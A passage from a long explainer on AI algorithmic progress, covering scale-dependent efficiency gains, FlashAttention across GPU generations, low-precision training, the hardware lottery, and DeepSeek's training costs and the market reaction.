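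The reconstruction also leaves out gains from better data and tokenizers. Loss is a poor guide to data quality, because changing the text also changes what the model has to predict. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for most of the improvement. Millidge suggests, for example, that Llama 2 probably retains more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the newer Qwen3 does. Nobody tests for that knowledge, so choosing better text makes a model look more efficient at the things people do test.

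Epoch AI finds this fairly persuasive. Ho's best guess for all progress in training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and network design alone can't plausibly explain that. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would mean a million-fold gain, yet their designs are fairly similar. Synthetic data, which a stronger model generates for a weaker one, can save a lot of compute, although the usual accounting leaves out the compute used for the stronger model.

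Gundlach gives a lower estimate for the contribution of data quality, a factor of two to four between GPT-2 and Karpathy's 2024 reproduction for a dataset of fixed size. He thinks how developers use data mattered more, for instance whether they repeat the same text many times. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view when it comes to performance on specialized benchmarks.

### Progress relative to what?

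If the gain from a technique grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is the baseline. Suppose a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and only increases the compute budget, by the historical factor of 4.1 a year. The model's efficiency relative to LSTMs still rises by about 63% a year, because each increase in compute widens the gap. Its gain over an ordinary "dense" Transformer, which uses the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

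Both measurements are correct. The first is how much compute an LSTM would need to match this year's model, and the second shows whether methods have improved on those of a few years ago. A forecaster who assumes the first figure reflects a steady supply of new ideas will expect progress to continue even if budgets stop growing.

The zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), cites later studies in which that gain also grows with compute. If those studies are right, efficiency would rise somewhat even against dense Transformers, and more of the total progress would depend on scale than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

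Using the paper's first version, Tillman also shows how much growing compute budgets contributed. With compute rising along the historical trend to 2025, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold over the LSTM, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that smaller gain still came from the Transformer.

### Large developers and limits on compute

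Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give. Developers whose budgets kept up with the trend saw gains in the thousands-fold range. A small laboratory could read the same papers and use the same code, but the techniques helped less at its scale. These techniques complement hardware, so they improve performance most for developers with the largest budgets.

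They also infer that limits on compute, whether from energy shortages, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress considerably. Developers whose budgets don't grow would stop gaining more from the techniques they already have. They might also miss new ones, since a technique that helps at 10^25 FLOP may look useless at 10^18.

Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago had reached a similar view earlier in 2025. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it on small models, where memory was not a problem, and it became important only when models grew. Three techniques that worked at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold on a model with 165 million parameters, compared with the 10- to 50-fold gains that the team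 attributes to the Transformer at large scale. Their preprint, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), concludes that hardware restrictions may slow progress but can't prevent all of it.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress had not slowed even as fewer laboratories could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that access to medium-sized experiments matters more than the ability to train the largest model.

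Forethought draws two consequences for policy. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. If much of that fall came from larger training runs, it would slow under the cap, and the case for restricting research would be weaker. Other proposals would let training runs keep growing while slowing the discovery of better algorithms. Tillman thinks this would be difficult, because scale makes good ideas easier to notice. For example, if a well-built Transformer is a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, even a badly built one might be a hundred times as efficient.

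### Davidson's reply

The argument matters most for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new chips. Forecasters estimate its likelihood partly from r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In many models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. If growing compute has inflated past estimates of efficiency, then estimates of r are too high as well.

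Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the distortion is small. A comparison with LSTMs covers many years of growth in compute. An AI company more likely compares its newest model with the one before, as in this example, for which Davidson made up the numbers:

1. In 2025 a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 a better one with 3 × 10^25.
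2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is a little over 3.
3. To remove the effect of scale, the company tries the 2026 methods with the old budget of 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

The measured gain is too high, but much less distorted than one measured across a thousandfold increase in compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' curves, tripling the compute raises the gain over an LSTM by only about half even for the Transformer, the most scale-dependent technique they studied.

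A small distortion could still matter for the forecast. In Davidson's example, a gain of 3.3 instead of 2.5 overstates the yearly growth rate, measured in logarithms, by about 30%. Existing estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1, according to Epoch AI, so an error of that size could change the conclusion. The reply concerns how companies measure techniques they have already found, so it does less to answer the worry that researchers with fixed compute would overlook techniques that only work at larger scale. Tillman thinks the effect on forecasts could go either way, because larger budgets may also allow better algorithms than any found so far.

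Davidson is guessing at how companies calculate their gains and asks them to publish the figures. A company that has already trained both models would need only one more run, at the older and smaller budget, to do the test in step 3. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and Tillman, also argues for publication, because AI companies hold the data that could settle the question.

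## FlashAttention and savings that depend on the chip

Counting FLOP leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data, and a waiting GPU costs as much per hour as a busy one. FlashAttention is a way of programming the Transformer's attention step to reduce this waiting without changing what the model computes. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) traced most of the delay to moving data between two kinds of GPU memory.

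### Why attention is slow

For a text of N tokens, attention's comparisons produce an N × N table of scores. Each layer runs several copies of this process at once, called heads, and each head produces its own table. The softmax function then turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results in that row.

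The A100, the Nvidia chip that Dao and colleagues used, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which it can read at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processors also has 192 KB of memory of its own. That comes to only about 20 MB, but it is roughly ten times as fast. Since the tables don't fit there, the standard program works like this:

1. It calculates the scores and writes the table to main memory.
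2. It reads the table back, applies softmax and writes the weights to main memory.
3. It reads the weights back and uses them to combine the tokens' values.

The table moves between the two memories four times. Softmax needs little arithmetic for each number it reads, so the processors are idle for much of the time these moves take.

### Working in blocks

FlashAttention loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into the fast memory, calculates that piece of the table, uses it and discards it. Each softmax weight depends on the total of the whole row, so the program keeps a running total. It corrects this total whenever it finds a larger score, because programs normally subtract the row's largest score first to avoid enormous numbers.

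Suppose a row has the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the program handles two at a time:

1. In the first block the largest score is 3, so the total is e^(1−3) + e^(3−3) = 1.14.
2. The second block contains a 5. The program multiplies the old total by e^(3−5), which gives 0.15.
3. It adds e^(2−5) + e^(5−5) = 1.05, for a new total of 1.20.

Processing the whole row at once also gives 1.20. The program corrects its partial output in the same way, so the result is exact apart from rounding.

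Training needs the table a second time, to work out how to adjust the parameters. The standard program stores it, while FlashAttention calculates the blocks again. Dao and colleagues measured the effect on the attention step of a medium-sized GPT-2 with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation (billion FLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
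| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention did 13% more calculation than standard attention in less than a fifth of the time. It is slightly less efficient by the FLOP-based measures used for AlexNet and the Transformer, which don't capture the time saved. These measures can also overstate a technique's benefit. Researchers had proposed many approximate forms of attention that needed far fewer FLOP but often ran no faster.

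### The memory for one table

At 4,096 tokens, one table has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, and takes 34 MB at two bytes per entry. FlashAttention-2 instead keeps one four-byte number per row, which takes 16 KB in total. It also needs space for the current block, but a 128 × 128 block takes only 33 KB at two bytes per entry.

Dao and colleagues measured total memory use with 8 heads and 16 texts at a time, or 128 tables in all. The standard program needed 17 GB, enough to hold every table about four times over, while FlashAttention needed 0.84 GB. At 65,536 tokens, a single table would take 8.6 GB and all 128 would take 1.1 terabytes, about 14 times the memory of the largest A100. FlashAttention processed texts of that length with 13.4 GB.

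The memory saving grows with the length of the text, from 1.6-fold at 128 tokens to 20-fold at 4,096. The speedup levels off, and in one test it was about 3.3-fold at both 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. According to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), computation and memory traffic still grow with the square of the length, although FlashAttention moves much less data at any given length.

### Four versions for three generations of chips

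Dao and colleagues warned that their code might not work on other types of GPU, and later teams have rewritten it for each new generation. The table gives speeds for 16-bit numbers. The speeds for the first two versions are calculated from the A100's peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second.

| Version | Nvidia generation | Share of peak speed | Trillion FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | Ampere (A100) | 25–40% | 78–125 |
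| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Ampere (A100) | 50–73% | 156–228 |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Hopper (H100) | up to 75% | up to 740 |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Blackwell (B200) | up to 71% | up to 1,613 |

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) roughly doubled the speed of the original FlashAttention on the same chip by dividing the work better among the chip's processors and cutting operations other than matrix multiplication. The A100 has special units for multiplying matrices, and any other operation takes about 16 times as long.

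FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed on the H100. That chip can multiply matrices while other units move data or calculate exponentials, but FlashAttention-2 mostly did these one at a time. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) overlaps them, so one group of threads works on softmax while another multiplies matrices.

FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200 because the chip lacks the matrix instruction it relied on, according to the blog of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. Blackwell also changed which part of the work is slow. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications take 2,048 clock cycles on Hopper and 1,024 on Blackwell, while the exponentials for softmax take 1,024 on both. On Hopper, the exponentials could finish while the matrix multiplications were still running, but on Blackwell they take just as long.

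Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, therefore calculate 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on units that would otherwise be partly idle. The polynomial is less accurate than the dedicated hardware, but rounding the result to 16 bits causes a much larger error. They also skip the running correction when a new largest score is only slightly higher than the old one, and correct for the difference at the end.

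On release, FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN, Nvidia's library. Nvidia then adopted many of its techniques and caught up. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) has since reported another 7.3% gain on average, though one of the four types of calculation tested became slightly slower.

FlashAttention's top speed rose sevenfold between its second and fourth versions, and so did the peak speed of the chips. New versions since 2023 have therefore mainly made use of the added speed of new hardware. Buyers of that hardware benefit greatly, but the new versions don't help people who still use an A100.

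### Fewer bits per number

Developers can also save memory and time by storing each number with fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the memory needed and the data moved, and it roughly doubles the speed of matrix multiplication on chips with units for the smaller format. A hundred billion parameters take 200 GB at 16 bits and about 50 GB at 4. Nvidia added 8-bit units in its Hopper chips and 4-bit units in Blackwell. Developers also use low precision to compress finished models, but using it in training is harder because small errors can build up over many steps.

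A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Ordinary rounding turns 0.1 into 0, so a parameter that receives many small updates in the same direction might never change. Large values cause a different problem, because neighboring numbers share a scale factor that fits the largest of them into the format's range. If one number is 600 and its neighbors are around 10, the program divides them all by 100, and the neighbors round to zero.

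Nvidia's NVFP4 format limits the damage by giving every 16 numbers their own scale factor. The training recipe in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) also rounds at random, so that 0.1 becomes 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.1. In addition, it mixes numbers together with a reversible transformation, which spreads an outlier over many of them. For 8-bit attention, Shah and colleagues found that smaller scaling blocks and this kind of mixing cut the error by a factor of 2.6 when the data contained outliers.

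*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, with a small gap late in training, and it was slightly worse at coding. Switching to higher precision near the end narrowed the gap in loss. By 2026 Nvidia had used NVFP4 to pretrain a 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and then the larger Ultra model.

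To check Ultra, the developers copied the model at three points in its training and continued training each copy in 16-bit for 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. Even a gap this small matters, because no method can remove most of the loss. Under the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues use, making up 0.4% at 10^24 FLOP would take nearly 40% more compute. Four-bit matrix units run up to four times as fast as 16-bit ones, so the technique probably still gives a large net saving, but a smaller one than the difference in speed. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) also cautions that its comparison of 4-bit recipes covers only medium-sized models, and that its conclusions may not hold for larger runs or for training after pretraining.

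Attention benefits less from low precision than the rest of the network does. In PyTorch's *Low Precision Flash Attention 4*, Meta engineers describe an 8-bit version, used to train the company's advertising model, that is up to 1.6 times as fast as the 16-bit version. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) explains that 4-bit units don't automatically speed up attention because, once the matrix products take less time, softmax and the conversion of its results take up most of what remains. In training, each set of numbers also enters two multiplications that need different scale factors. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), preparing two copies of each set can take a substantial part of the training time, so its method shares one scale factor across a block of 32 tokens, which lets a single copy serve both multiplications.

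In 2026, 16-bit training is still the baseline for comparison. Meta uses 8-bit training in production, and DeepSeek used it earlier. Nvidia ran the large 4-bit training runs described here, and it has an interest in showing that its newest format works.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had convolution and the basic method for adjusting a network's parameters, but ordinary processors couldn't do enough multiplications at once to train deep networks. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics and video games, could. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats.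 A year later, other researchers did the same job with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worried that specialized chips would make it more expensive to try unusual methods. Capsule networks, for instance, were meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which are built for large matrix multiplications. The equivariant networks that Brehmer and colleagues tested had a milder version of this problem.

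Sutton's premise is that compute keeps getting cheaper, but new chips speed up some operations much more than others. Matrix multiplication is about 2.3 times as fast on a B200 as on an H100, while exponentials are only about 13% faster. A method that depended mainly on exponentials would have gained little from the new chip, and researchers might have concluded that it scaled badly. Sutton's account of which methods made the best use of growing computation therefore partly reflects which methods suited the chips that companies chose to build.

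Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. The Transformer suits GPUs much better than the LSTM does, but it also did better when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by FLOP alone. The chips may still have influenced that result indirectly, since researchers spent years improving the design that ran well on them. Hooker makes a convincing case that unsuitable hardware delayed neural networks. It is much harder to show that today's hardware is holding back something better, because nobody knows how capsule networks would have done with twenty years of chips designed for them.

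### Chips that follow the methods

Sutton's defenders can reply that hardware adapts to successful methods. Nvidia added matrix units and low-precision formats to its GPUs after neural networks became a major use for them, and it is now adapting its GPUs to attention. According to Zadouri and colleagues, the B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast as the B200. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, reports that the next generation, Rubin, calculates them two to four times as fast as the GB200 system, which uses the same generation of chips as the B200. Rubin also has five times the GB200's 4-bit speed. Newer chips are removing the bottleneck that FlashAttention-4 worked around in software.

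Hooker had anticipated much of this. By the essay's figures, a new chip took two or three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it paid off only if people would still want it for the same work more than three years later. Manufacturers therefore build for methods that have already succeeded commercially. The reply is a good reason to expect Transformers to keep benefiting from new hardware, but it gives no reason to expect the same for an idea that performs too badly on today's chips to interest a manufacturer.

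Easier programming may help such ideas more. Hooker wanted it to be easier to try new combinations of algorithm, software and chip, and that is starting to happen. FlashAttention-4 compiles in about 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for its predecessor, and Zadouri and colleagues think that people with a few months' experience of GPU programming can now extend it. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an AI agent that wrote attention programs for Hopper and Blackwell. Overall, they ran 1.10 times as fast as the best existing programs on Hopper and 1.07 times as fast on Blackwell, although Nvidia's library was still faster in some common cases on Blackwell. Attention is among the most heavily studied programs in the field, so an agent might do worse with an unfamiliar method.

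### Who benefits

The code for all four versions is free. The first version also ran on older and cheaper cards, and the gain was slightly larger on the RTX 3090, a gaming card, than on the A100 because the 3090's main memory is slower. FlashAttention therefore helped small groups, and the memory it saved let them train on texts that would not otherwise have fit on their GPUs.

Later versions of FlashAttention mainly benefit people with the latest data-center chips. *MpFA* (2026) explains that even within the Blackwell generation, attention programs written for consumer chips can't make full use of data-center chips, so developers have to redesign the programs. AMD's chips need different code again, and *Attention Decode on AMD MI450 GPUs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write it. People who don't own the latest chips can narrow the gap by renting them. *Flash-MSA* (Nanduru,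 2026) describes how one developer rented H100s and B200s and, using FlashAttention-4's code as a reference, wrote the first efficient open-source programs for training a new kind of attention.

Developers have used much of the saving to process longer texts. In the original paper by Dao and colleagues, training a small GPT-2 on texts of 1,000 tokens took 4.7 days with Megatron-LM, an established training program, and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. With texts four times as long, FlashAttention took 3.6 days, still less than Megatron-LM took on the shorter texts, and the model predicted text better.

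Language models could usually take at most about 2,000 tokens until 2022 or so, and in 2023 Anthropic's Claude could take 100,000. That increase multiplies the attention work per token by 50. Speed per chip rose only 13 to 21 times from the first FlashAttention on an A100 to the fourth on a B200, so longer texts can more than use up the gain. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026) describes inputs of hundreds of thousands of tokens, at which attention again becomes the most demanding part of running a model. Several leading open-weight models now use sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons between tokens and so, unlike FlashAttention, changes what the model computes.

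## DeepSeek and training with fewer chips

Chinese developers have had trouble buying Nvidia's best chips since October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, until a second rule stopped those sales in late 2023. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before it answers.

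In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best US models of 2024. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. Many people concluded that good engineering could replace hardware.

### How the mixture-of-experts works

In an ordinary Transformer layer, every token passes through the same small network after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 61 layers, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and all but the first three contain 256 experts plus a shared one that every token uses. Each of these layers works as follows:

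1. It compares the token's list of 7,168 numbers with a learned list for each of the 256 experts, which gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight and the shared expert process the token.
4. It adds up the results, giving the eight chosen experts weights in proportion to their scores.

An expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 parameters, or about 44 million. The layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) shows that the experts hold nearly all of the network:

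| Part of V3 | Parameters (billion) | Used for each token (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 656.5 | 23.0 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Everything else | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Total | 671 | about 37 |

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula C = 6ND is the number of parameters used for each token, which is 37 billion for DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If every token had used all 671 billion parameters, the estimate would be about 18 times as large.

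The real saving is smaller than that, because a dense network of the same size would probably have predicted text better. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is a fairer comparison. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 11 times as much compute as V3's. V3's base version still did better in DeepSeek's tests, especially in code and mathematics. Part of that lead may come from the training text, in which DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code.

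A mixture-of-experts model can fail if most tokens go to the same few experts, because the GPUs that hold those experts are overloaded while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small score adjustment that affects only which experts the layer picks. Suppose expert A scores 0.70 and expert B scores 0.69 for the last expert slot for a token, while A is overloaded and B is underused. After every training step, the program lowers A's adjustment by 0.001 and raises B's by the same amount, so B gets the slot after six steps.

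The design reduces calculation but not memory use. All 671 billion parameters take 1,250 GB at 16 bits each, and they have to be in memory because the next token may need any of them. When DeepSeek generates text for its users, it runs V3 on at least 320 GPUs, each holding one expert from every layer. This is cheap per user for a company that serves many people at once, but a person with one machine can't use V3 that way.

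### Attention memory and communication

When a Transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recalculate them. V3 has 128 attention heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers. With standard attention, it would need to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead compresses each token's information into 512 numbers and stores these with 64 more that carry the token's position. A learned matrix can reconstruct the keys and values for all the heads from the 512 numbers.

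That leaves 576 numbers instead of 32,768, a 57-fold reduction. For a text of 128,000 tokens, with 61 layers and two bytes per number, the memory falls from about 512 GB to 9 GB. Other developers had already reduced this memory by letting heads share keys and values, so the advantage over their models is smaller than 57-fold.

The H800's slow links were a problem for training. Each layer's experts were spread across 64 GPUs in eight machines, so tokens had to travel to their experts and back. DeepSeek found that this communication took about as long as the calculation, so GPUs that waited for it would have been idle about half the time.

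DeepSeek's solution was to work on two batches at once. While the tokens of one batch are in transit, the GPUs process the other. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because links inside a machine were 3.2 times as fast as those between machines. A token is sent to each machine once over the slow link, then reaches the experts there over the fast ones. The overlap hides nearly all of the communication time, but it requires two copies of the parameters, and 20 of the 132 processors on each GPU handle only communication. DeepSeek expects the method to keep working for larger models as long as the ratio of computation to communication stays the same. The method doesn't help someone with a single machine, who has no traffic between machines to hide.

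V3 also did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in smaller trial runs changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek needed 180,000 GPU-hours for every trillion tokens, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. It multiplied the total hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
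| Extending the length of text it can take | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of GPU-hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to V3's design and predicts that training would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It concludes that the model still follows earlier scaling laws. It puts the cost at $2.9 million, mostly because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

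Other developers' figures also make V3 look less exceptional. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives the chip-hours for several open models, including two dense ones, Olmo 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI and Apertus from Swiss universities. The FLOP figures below are calculated using the formula.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP | Chip-hours | FLOP per chip-hour |
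|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million (H800) | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 million (H100) | 0.9 × 10^18 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 million (H200) | 1.1 × 10^18 |

DeepSeek got only slightly more calculation out of each chip-hour than the Apertus team did, despite using faster 8-bit arithmetic. Its work on communication seems mainly to have made up for the H800's slower links between chips. V3 was cheap to train mostly because its mixture-of-experts design required less calculation.

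The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. The report states that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits salaries and the cost of buying chips instead of renting them. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, not including buildings or networking. V3's later training also used examples from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, whose training is not included in the table.

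Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 was roughly what the existing trend predicted. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, that costs for a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was close to US models seven to ten months older. In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to achieve the expected cost reduction. Amodei runs a competitor and used the essay to defend export controls, so he had reasons to play down the result. But his arithmetic holds up. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, partly because it was a somewhat weaker model.

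### The cost of R1

DeepSeek trained R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base version, using problems in mathematics and programming. Older methods needed a second network, often as large as the first, to estimate how high an answer should score. DeepSeek's method instead compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. If 4 answers out of 16 are right and only right answers earn a point, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely, because they score 0.25 below it.

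DeepSeek gave the cost of this stage when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. The stage took about 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. That is 5% of the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, and brings the total for both to about $5.9 million. The total again leaves out preparatory work, some of which DeepSeek did with smaller models on A100s.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

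DeepSeek's app had become very popular by the end of January 2025, and investors began to doubt that AI companies would need so many chips. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that shares also fell by more than 19% at the chip designer Broadcom and more than 15% at the manufacturer TSMC.

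The investors who sold reasoned that if a good model takes a tenth of the chips, developers will buy fewer of them. Others answered with the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in many more places. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, invoked the paradox in a post about DeepSeek. Nvidia praised DeepSeek's model and called it a good example of using more compute at inference, which requires chips.

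More efficient methods can reduce or increase the demand for chips, depending on how much more AI people use when its price falls. Suppose a new method lets the same chips do ten times as much work, and the price of AI falls to a tenth. If people then use five times as much AI, they need half as many chips. If they use 20 times as much, they need twice as many. This increase, known as the Jevons paradox, occurs when the price elasticity of demand is greater than 1.

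### Chip sales and capital spending since

Nvidia reported revenue of $39.3 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the fall. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it reported $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centers. Revenue had nearly tripled in 21 months. The amount of compute sold must have grown faster, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. If price-performance kept improving at the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for 2023 to 2025, the amount of compute sold grew about sixfold.

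The buyers' accounts show the same trend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of their total for 2024. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times the 2024 total. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and puts the five companies' spending at up to $828 billion. Not all of this pays for chips, but AI infrastructure accounts for most of the increase.

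So the prediction that developers would buy fewer chips was wrong for the industry as a whole, at least through 2026. It is less clear that cheaper AI caused the growth. Companies had planned large increases before DeepSeek drew attention outside China, and they might have spent as much if V3 had never appeared. Some of the spending is also a bet on future demand. Four of the five companies spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in, and worries about this contributed to a sharp fall in technology shares at the end of October. A Jevons effect requires people to use more AI because it got cheaper, and capital spending is only indirect evidence of that.

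Meta's results for the same quarter show that it is planning for both. It expects the cost efficiency of Muse, its AI model, to improve more than tenfold within a year. In the same announcement, it raised the lower end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. Meta considers Muse very expensive to run now and is counting on the improvement to make it profitable once it has enough users.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2026

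DeepSeek still wanted more compute after V3's success. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was never money but the embargo on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, a later version of V3, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and the company planned to use more.

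It did so with V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, and the formula gives the training compute for each:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

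V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, yet its base version beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's tests. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek combined better methods with a larger model and tripled the compute. V4-Pro did better than V4-Flash on factual knowledge and the most complex tasks.

Both models can take a million tokens of text. V4 alternates between two kinds of attention. One compresses earlier tokens and then uses only a selection of them, while the other compresses them much more heavily but uses them all. With a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per new token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more parameters. DeepSeek wants to use this saving for longer texts and longer reasoning, which will take up much of it.

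DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning trails the best US models by about three to six months. In the company's internal test of agentic work, it came close to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was about half a year old. On public agent tests, it matched Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and was slightly behind the leading closed models. Moonshot's K2 models are also mixtures-of-experts, with about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are used for each token. Developers choose the tests and tune their models with well-known ones in mind, so their benchmarks are weak evidence of the size of the gap. Still, six months is a small gap for companies with a small fraction of their competitors' chips.

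The shortage may show more in research than in finished models. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI and other US companies devoted huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet customers' demand. He gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading US companies within three to five years. If he is right, efficient training solves only part of the problem, because the $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes research experiments and the compute needed to serve customers.

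### Learning from US models' outputs

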